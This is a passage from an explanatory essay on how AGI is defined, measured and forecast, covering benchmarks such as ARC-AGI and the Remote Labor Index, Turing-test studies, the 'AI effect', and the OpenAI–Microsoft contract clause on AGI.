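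Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they expect the most advanced models to have the greatest impact, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, an American database of occupations, as rival benchmarks do. This is a disagreement about what "valuable work" means, and both rankings may be accurate for the work each group selected. Differences in the graders, or in the tools the models had, could also explain the reversal.

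The scoring rule matters as much as the choice of work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a professional's, and the system gets credit only if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, met this standard on 15.8 per cent of projects, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best system when the benchmark appeared.

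A system that meets 65 per cent of the client's requirements on every project would score 65 per cent under a rule like Epoch's and zero under the Remote Labor Index's. A journalist could report either figure as the share of the work that AI can do. The 65 per cent figure would be more useful to an employee who plans to correct the system's drafts, and the zero to a client who wants to stop hiring freelancers.

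### Forecasts that depend on the question

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends even more heavily on the definition than a test does, because there is no machine to examine yet. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers from the same population using two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

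An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the forecast dates for machines that can do every task (high-level machine intelligence) and every occupation (full automation) should be close together. But the 352 machine-learning researchers surveyed in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) expected full automation much later than high-level machine intelligence. Their average forecast was a 50 per cent chance of full automation within 122 years.

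The gap remained in the 2023 survey. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave full automation a 50 per cent chance by 2116, about 70 years after the equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence. The 2116 date was 48 years earlier than the 2022 survey's. AI has changed a great deal since 2023, so neither 2023 forecast is a good guide to current opinion, but the gap between them is still good evidence of how much forecasts depend on the question asked.

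The definition may not be the only reason the two dates differ. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who had just thought about these specific jobs might well give a later date than someone who had been thinking about "tasks" in general. Some respondents may also have felt that an occupation involves more than its tasks. Either way, two companies could each report "when researchers expect AI to outperform humans" and give dates 70 years apart, depending on which result they quoted.

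Even the name of a milestone can be ambiguous. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that used the abbreviation HLMI for two milestones. "Human-level machine intelligence" meant that machines could do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while "high-level machine intelligence" meant that they could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could therefore meet the first definition while failing at nearly a tenth of paid tasks and costing more than human workers.

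The choice of respondents also makes forecasts harder to compare. An influential early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom received 170 answers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 came from people at a conference on AGI, and only 29 from researchers on a list of the most cited in AI. People who attend a conference on building AGI probably find it more feasible than other researchers do, whatever definition they are given.

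Two forecasts from 2026 differ in both respects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel in April and May. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as a human would to employ. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039.

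These later figures are conditional, so they make AGI sound more certain than the panel thought it was. Multiplying the medians gives rough overall odds of 20 per cent by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25) and 40 per cent by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50). The article also defines the milestone carefully but not consistently. A footnote describes it as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder standard than the 90th percentile.

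Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a much earlier date. In November 2026, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent. He uses this term for a machine that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. Most people could not do the work of an excellent tax lawyer, let alone match excellent professionals in every other office job, so a machine could be a Minimal AGI long before it met the panel's definition.

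The difference may reflect more than the definitions, because Legg also helped to found a company that is trying to build AGI. Legg may know more than the panel about what is coming, or may be more optimistic about it. Separating these influences would require asking the same people about both definitions, or different groups about the same one.

The institute also put its question to superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Their median year was 2047, three years before the experts'. With the definition fixed, it made little difference which of these two groups answered. The comparison doesn't include people who run AI companies, whose forecasts may differ much more.

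A more demanding definition does not always produce a later date. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. Few humans could pass that test, but Hassabis's date is close to Legg's. The choice of definition would hardly affect the forecast of someone who thinks machines will go from ordinary to exceptional ability within a year or two, but it could move the date by decades for someone who expects slow progress.

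Forecasters can also define a milestone clearly and still not know which test result corresponds to it. The AI Futures Project predicts when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters originally relied on "time horizons", a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a software task can take a person before AI systems become unreliable at it. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. An AI that can finish a month-long task alone might still be unable to replace the engineers who decide which tasks are worth doing.

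Lifland and colleagues now prefer "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly the gain (uplift minus one) is doubling and extend the trend. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain would be 0.5. After one doubling they would be twice as fast, and after another, three times as fast. Uplift is closer to the milestone than a time horizon is, because it measures what a company would lose by giving up AI. The forecasters still have to judge how large the uplift must be before a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

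## Do the criteria change once machines meet them, and is that a mistake?

A forecast of an AI milestone is useful only if people still accept the milestone when a machine reaches it, and often they haven't. The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) popularised a one-line version, which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

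### A list that shrinks with every success

Wang traces the effect to a common definition of AI as the use of computers to solve problems that only the human mind can solve. Let H be the set of problems that people can solve and M the set that machines can currently solve. On this definition, the problems that require intelligence are those in H but not in M. When a program solves one of them, that problem joins M and no longer counts as requiring intelligence, so machines can never be credited with solving a problem that requires intelligence.

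A list from 1950 might have included chess, translation and algebra. Researchers would have crossed them off one by one without ever counting a machine as intelligent. This follows from the definition and doesn't require anyone to be unfair to machines.

People may also change their minds without relying on such a definition. The psychologists Santoro and Monin looked for this in five studies with 5,111 participants, reported in *The AI Effect* (2023). They first sorted 20 human attributes into those that people thought AI shared, such as using logic or language, and those that people saw as distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs.

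According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Monin works, the researchers split around 800 people into two groups for the main test. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. The AI group gave higher ratings to distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships, than the tree group did.

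This is only part of the AI effect that computer scientists complain about. Participants rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligent, and someone can come to value morality more without valuing logic less. They also gave their ratings soon after reading, so the change may not last. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will get used to advances in AI and stop adjusting their idea of what it means to be human.

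### Three kinds of change

There can be good reasons to change a criterion after a machine has met it, even though doing so looks like cheating. Suppose the imaginary board-game laboratory's program learns newly invented games from their rules and beats half of the volunteers, as the laboratory promised, but the laboratory's critics still aren't satisfied.

One critic objects that real intelligence includes a sense of humour. This is a change of concept, because the laboratory never promised humour. A second agrees that the program can learn board games but wants to see it learn card games, in which players hide information from each other. This is a change of test, because the concept is still learning unfamiliar games. A third discovers that a simple search routine could win all the new games without learning anything about them. This is a correction, because the concept is the same but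 the old test was easier than everyone thought, so passing it is weaker evidence of learning.

To work out which of these has happened, an observer can compare what people wrote before and after the result. If the definition is different, the concept has changed. If it is the same, people who have moved to a harder test will still credit the machine with whatever the old test was meant to show, while people making a correction will withdraw some of that credit.

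Changing a criterion after a machine meets it is a correction only if there is evidence for the change beyond the machine's success. Otherwise it is another case of the AI effect. The evidence might be that the machine fails at closely related tasks, or that someone published the same objection before the result. Critics should also apply the new criterion to people. If they give a program no credit for winning with memorised openings, they should give none to a human player who does the same.

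### Chess

In 1950 Claude Shannon, who later co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, published a design for a chess program. He argued that because people generally think skilful chess requires thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that a program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

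IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. It used specially built chips to examine more than 100 million positions a second, and evaluated them using rules its engineers had refined with help from grandmasters. It could not play other games, such as draughts, or discuss poetry.

By February 1996, Hofstadter already no longer believed that chess required thought, as he told the New York Times after Deep Blue won one game of an earlier match that it went on to lose. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but had concluded that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

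The historian Nathan Ensmenger argues in *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that the choice of chess changed the course of AI research. *Drosophila* is the fruit fly that geneticists used in much of their early work, and AI researchers hoped that chess would be just as useful a model of something larger. Shannon had described two ways for a program to choose a move. It could examine every possible move to a fixed depth, or it could look further ahead along a few promising lines, as human players seem to do. Regular tournaments between programs began in 1970, and they rewarded winning by any method. By the end of the decade, programs that examined every move on fast computers were usually beating the more selective ones. Programmers had learned how to win at chess but had learned much less about how people choose a move. McCarthy complained in 1997 that geneticists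 would mainly have ended up with "very fast fruit flies" if they had bred their flies for racing.

There is strong evidence that the change of opinion about chess was mostly a correction. People had expected a winning program to need general abilities, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, could only play chess. Two decades before the match, Newell and Simon had tied intelligence to finding good candidate solutions early, whereas Deep Blue relied heavily on examining bad ones very quickly. Wang notes that people don't usually regard trying every possibility as intelligent, even when it solves the problem perfectly.

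Some people went further and concluded that chess doesn't take intelligence in humans either. The match didn't support that conclusion, because Kasparov wasn't examining 100 million positions a second, as the computer was.

### The Turing test

Turing treated success in his imitation game as sufficient but not necessary for thinking. He predicted, in effect, that machines would fool interrogators at least 30 per cent of the time.

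Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run a series of such tests. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly rephrases a user's statements as questions.

| Year | How often interrogators judged each program human | How often they judged real people human |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 49.7%, ELIZA 22%, GPT-3.5 20% | 66% |
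| 2024 | GPT-4 54%, ELIZA 22% | 67% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 73%, LLaMa-3.1 56%, ELIZA 23%, GPT-4o 21% | The remaining share in each pairing, so 27% against GPT-4.5 |

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) gave each participant one conversation partner and asked whether it was human. Their next study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), was closer to Turing's game. Participants talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. Jones and Bergen registered their plans in advance and ran the experiment on two separate populations. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, both comfortably beat Turing's forecast, and participants chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real human.

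The 2025 study still differs from Turing's original comparison, in which the machine has to do as well as a man pretending to be a woman. But it would be hard to argue that this detail separates the models from thinking machines.

Before any model reached this level, Jones and Bergen (2023) argued in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, the earliest of the three studies, that the test was still useful for assessing natural communication and deception, despite its limitations as a measure of intelligence. They found that participants based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35 per cent) and on social and emotional traits (27 per cent). They later wrote that the 2025 result had implications for the debate about what kind of intelligence language models show. They did not treat it as settling whether the models think, although Turing's sufficient condition suggests that it would.

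This is also a correction, and it is better documented than the one over chess. Some AI researchers had called the test a harmful distraction as early as 1995. The 2025 results add to the doubt, since GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can solve far more problems. A test that scores these two programs about the same is probably measuring how human their conversation seems. Interrogators in the 2024 study also mistook real humans for machines about a third of the time, even though those humans could think.

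The correction doesn't rule out changing the test to a better version of the game, with longer conversations or expert interrogators, but there seems to be little demand for one. When the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence in September 2026, it still listed the imitation game but could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models.

### The ARC-AGI series

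François Chollet, a former Google engineer, released the first version of the ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each task shows a few examples of how one pattern of coloured squares turns into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new pattern. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, bases them on Chollet's idea of intelligence as skill at learning new things. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

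According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an important feature of the tasks is that they "remain hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans". This is the rule that produces the AI effect, since it selects problems in H but not in M. It does less harm here because ARC Prize uses it to choose test tasks and has a separate definition of AGI. Chollet also gave the rule a stopping point, writing in December 2024 that people will know AGI has arrived when they can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

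| Version | Human results | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 33% at the start of the 2024 competition | 55.5% by the end of the competition; 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | At least two members of the public solved each task | 24% for the best entry in the 2025 competition | 91.25% for the best entry in the 2026 competition |
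| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | People solved every environment | 0.26% for the best AI | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, depending on the set-up |

ARC Prize (2024) called its first competition an experiment to find out whether AGI needed new ideas. OpenAI's o3 then did far better than any entry. Science News reported that it cost about $30 per task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. Some researchers considered the result a breakthrough towards AGI, while others began to question the test. Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, called it "so specific and weird" that it had nothing general about it. José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València suggested that it might only measure image recognition, because earlier language models had solved similar puzzles when someone described the grids in words. A system with enough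 computing power could also generate every possible answer and pick the best.

These objections are proposed corrections, whereas ARC Prize continued to credit the old results. ARC Prize (2025) said that its test had "pinpointed the arrival" of AI systems that reason before answering. It made the coloured-grid puzzles harder for ARC-AGI-2, then replaced them in ARC-AGI-3 with small games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The organisers previewed these games in 2025, when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored only 24 per cent, so the new test was not a response to machines beating the old one.

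The new games were very hard for AI at first. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 7.8 per cent in July 2026. OpenAI attributed much of this low score to the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see, use and remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent; the perfect human score in the table is for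 people collectively.

ARC Prize therefore ran GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and the run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent.

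OpenAI had an obvious interest in the set-up that gave the higher score. But applying the rule to people supports its argument, since human players can remember what they were thinking one move earlier. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both results, which are misleading only when someone mixes them. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7 per cent, still about eight times Sol's.

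Astra also disproved ARC Prize's prediction that AI would need many more actions than people to learn a game, even when it eventually won. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize reported this and called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization", but did not call it AGI.

The team had taken this position before. In 2025, according to The Decoder, it wrote of the gap between humans and AI, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI". When it launched the full test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The two statements are consistent because they make passing the test necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Turing had made the opposite claim for his game. Still, ARC Prize had put "AGI" in the name of its test and offered prizes for closing the gap between human and artificial intelligence,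 so people could easily have expected a perfect score to mean more.

The ARC-AGI series has mainly changed its test. Its definition of AGI has stayed the same, and the organisers still credit machines with what they achieved on earlier versions. The critics' proposed corrections also have some support. The Decoder argued, as machines were beating ARC-AGI-2, that laboratories will optimise for any target with a large enough reward, and that success doesn't mean AI thinks like a human. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that is mixed evidence. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with an openly available language model and no internet connection. It had no training on the test games and learned them by trying short series of actions and recording which rules it had confirmed or ruled out, which is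 close to the ability the test is meant to measure. But Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices, some made specifically for these competitions.

ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to classify than earlier versions. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it is due in early 2027 and will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. By then ARC-AGI-3 may have little left to measure, as GPT-6.2 Astra has already scored 100 per cent with the adapter, although the best standard score is 81.2 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.2. If ordinary people can do the new tasks, ARC-AGI-4 will be another change of test. If only unusually inventive people can, ARC Prize will have dropped its rule that tasks should be easy for humans, and "any skill a human can" acquire will have come to mean the skills of a few exceptional people.

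### Criteria that get easier

People have also lowered the standard for AGI by dropping tasks that machines can't do, which is the reverse of the AI effect. Science News describes an early meaning that covered every task a human could perform, including physical ones such as fixing a car. As robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most of the field narrowed this to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones, such as coding and writing accurate prose. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

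These are changes of concept, because the definitions are different. Leaving out physical tasks is easy enough to defend. Players in Turing's 1950 imitation game communicated by typed messages because he wanted to separate people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones, and a person who loses the use of their hands doesn't become less intelligent. This argument doesn't depend on how well robots can do physical tasks.

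"Economically valuable" is harder to defend as part of a definition of intelligence, because looking after a sick parent takes much the same skill whether or not anyone pays for it. OpenAI's 2018 definition mentions economically valuable work but doesn't restrict it to work done on computers, so on a plain reading it includes plumbing and nursing. Anyone who uses it to judge a chatbot on desk work alone has narrowed the definition again.

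Some people now expect AGI to perform at a much higher level. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence, and that others are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely produce a coherent sentence. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn much better than a person after reading far less, which by definition no human can do.

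Definitions of AGI can therefore cover fewer kinds of task than older ones did but require much better performance at each. A household robot with the all-round abilities of an average adult would come close to the old idea of AGI, but it would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which excludes physical work and requires better than 90th-percentile performance at the rest.

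## What happens when contracts and public claims depend on an undefined "AGI"?

The companies trying to build AGI do not agree on what it is, and OpenAI has published more than one definition. Its 2018 charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" and better than humans at most economically valuable work. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also from OpenAI, has a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that answered every question better than an expert, but did nothing until asked, might meet the looser definition but not the charter's, because it would not be autonomous. Press summaries add further variants. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public definition as covering "cognitive tasks" that a system performs at least as well as a human. This version leaves out physical work and, unlike the charter's, requires a system only to match humans.

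*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by researchers at Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold with several levels and rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well it performs. A "competent" AGI would match the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "virtuoso" one would match the top 1 per cent. Anyone who uses the framework has to name a level before announcing that AGI has arrived. Two of the company's founders still define AGI differently from each other. Legg's "Minimal AGI" needs only the abilities of a typical person, while Hassabis expects the full range of human abilities.

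Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta aimed to build general intelligence, but admitted in an interview that he had no short definition of it. In July 2025 he switched to the term "personal superintelligence", which he described mainly by what it would do for its users, without giving a criterion for success.

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the term AGI imprecise and preferred "powerful AI", by which he meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. An outsider could check how long the system works alone, but checking whether it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner would be about as hard as checking whether it is AGI.

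### The clause in the Microsoft contract

Companies can live with these differences while AGI is only an ambition, but OpenAI and Microsoft wrote the term into a contract. Software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's announcements, beginning with a July 2019 post in which OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

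OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying that any such system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The clause was meant to let a non-profit board keep the most powerful technology out of the hands of a single investor.

The charter's wording was a poor trigger for it, though. Suppose machines could do all desk work and no manual work, and that desk work made up 60 per cent of wages but 45 per cent of jobs. The machines would outperform humans at "most" work if the parties counted wages, but not if they counted jobs. Two honest lawyers could disagree about which to count. The side that would gain from a declaration had the final say, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI could also use the threat of a declaration as leverage without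 making one.

OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a financial threshold for AGI, which was easier to measure. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition rather than a replacement. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold gave Microsoft some protection against an early declaration of AGI.

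The $100 billion profit figure makes sense as a term in an investment contract, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay what it had promised. It is close to useless as a measure of intelligence. A company might earn that much from a dull program that everyone needs, while a laboratory would earn nothing from a brilliant program it gave away. The figure also left some doubt, because the "ability to generate" profits, unlike profits already earned, has to be forecast, and the two companies could have disagreed about the forecast too.

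Meanwhile the clause was making it harder to raise money. Data Center Dynamics relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was discussing whether to remove it, because Microsoft might hesitate to pay for data centres costing $100 billion or more if it could lose the resulting technology. Altman told a conference that the founders had not known how much capital they would need, and that if they had, "we would have picked a different structure."

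In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a more conventional company. It stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it missed a year-end deadline, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. The negotiations left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27 per cent and rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. Under the new agreement, OpenAI also no longer has the final say on whether it has reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts must verify any such claim (OpenAI, 2025).

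A verdict from the panel that AGI had been reached would still end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would expire in 2030 at the latest. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other developers through its cloud service lasted "until" AGI. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power.

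| Agreement | What depended on AGI | Who decided | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Whether Microsoft's licence covered a system | OpenAI's board | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work |
| 2023, as reported | The same | OpenAI's board | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | Revenue share, research rights, cloud exclusivity | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Unpublished |
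| April 2026 | Nothing that the companies announced | Nobody | None needed; the terms run to 2030 and 2032 |

The panel dealt with Microsoft's fear that OpenAI would judge its own work, but the experts would still have needed a criterion for AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had published no clear definition, no criteria and no names of experts. Without an agreed criterion, the experts would have had to use their own, so whoever picked them would in effect have picked the definition. Delay could also have been expensive. If OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of $50 billion in annual revenue, to take invented figures, each year of deliberation would have cost OpenAI $10 billion.

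Neither chief executive seemed to find the term very useful. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said that a company declaring its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had written in March that it now saw the first AGI as one in a series of increasingly useful systems. That is a reasonable view of the technology, but the contract needed a single date for payments to stop.

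In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. They did not publish the definition. Two months later they rewrote the agreement without mentioning AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

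They are probably right, although the companies did not explain what had happened to the research rights that once depended on the panel. It is harder to know how much of the change was due to the lack of a definition of AGI. OpenAI also wanted to sell through other companies' clouds, and had announced a partnership with Amazon in February, so it might have wanted to renegotiate even if AGI had been clearly defined.

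Fixed dates gave the companies certainty but removed the protection that the clause was meant to provide. If OpenAI builds something extraordinary in 2027, Microsoft's licence will cover it for another five years. In 2019, the non-profit board had the power to prevent this.

### "AGI has arrived"

About four months after the clause disappeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had probably built AGI. He was discussing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Early in the conversation, he recalled reading Turing's 1950 paper and summed up its starting point as "Intelligent is not well-defined." The interviewer, who planned to ask him later what AGI was, said it sounded as if that question was still unsettled, and Brockman replied, "Well, there you go, yes." He went on to call the release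 the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we’re there."

A year earlier, that remark could have started an expensive dispute over whether OpenAI had declared AGI. A personal opinion in an interview probably would not have counted as a declaration. But the public description of the October 2025 terms did not say what form a declaration had to take, so Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether the remark qualified. By September 2026, he could make it without affecting what OpenAI owed.

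On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained its model Astra. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) gives the number as 100,000, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that Huang promised 400,000 more. On the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. The Next Web took this as a sign that Nvidia and OpenAI saw the model differently. That may be so, but someone who believed that AGI had arrived could also have good reason to call for caution.

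Huang had made a similar announcement in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved, as Fortune (2026) reported. Fridman's question did offer a criterion, though an odd one, because a company's valuation depends on investors' mood as well as on who runs it. According to TechSpot, Huang pointed to the success of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and thought an AI could run a billion-dollar company, but not Nvidia. On a later Nvidia earnings call, he called the AGI milestone senseless. He also said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which would normally make it narrow AI.

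If AGI had already arrived in March by Fridman's test, a second arrival in September makes sense only if Huang meant something else by the term, and he did not say what. The AGI Society, which runs the field's conferences and journal, examined both men's statements and found that neither included a definition, a test or a threshold. It also noted that no test for AGI is generally accepted. It then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, which neither executive had done.

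That comparison shows how much the answer depends on the missing definition. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Someone who thinks of intelligence as mathematical reasoning could call Astra finished based on the first score, while someone who wants a machine to take over technical jobs could call it incomplete based on the second. Nobody had tested Astra on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

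The society also questioned which machine the claim was about. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model more capable than Astra had generated the proposed proof, and Astra had then translated it into formal language and verified it. This is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but weaker evidence of what Astra can do alone.

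Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as objecting that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester, a consultancy, agreed that the claim sounded more like marketing than measurement. But it also criticised Marcus for helping to write one definition of AGI and then arguing from a different list of ten tasks, some of which it thought were closer to superintelligence. That criticism is fair, because a critic who asks for a definition should keep to one. Even so, Huang's claim lacks a definition regardless of what Marcus wrote.

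The immediate damage seems to have been small. Roytburg's article was about why investors did not care. They could already read Astra's benchmark results, and the word AGI gave them no information about what else the model could do.

### The case that AGI already exists

Seven months before Astra, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a Nature commentary by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, argued much more carefully for the same conclusion. It defines general intelligence and defends the standard it uses. Science And Sciencibility's summary of the same title (2026) gives the definition as the ability to convincingly imitate a person's "broad, flexible cognitive competence".

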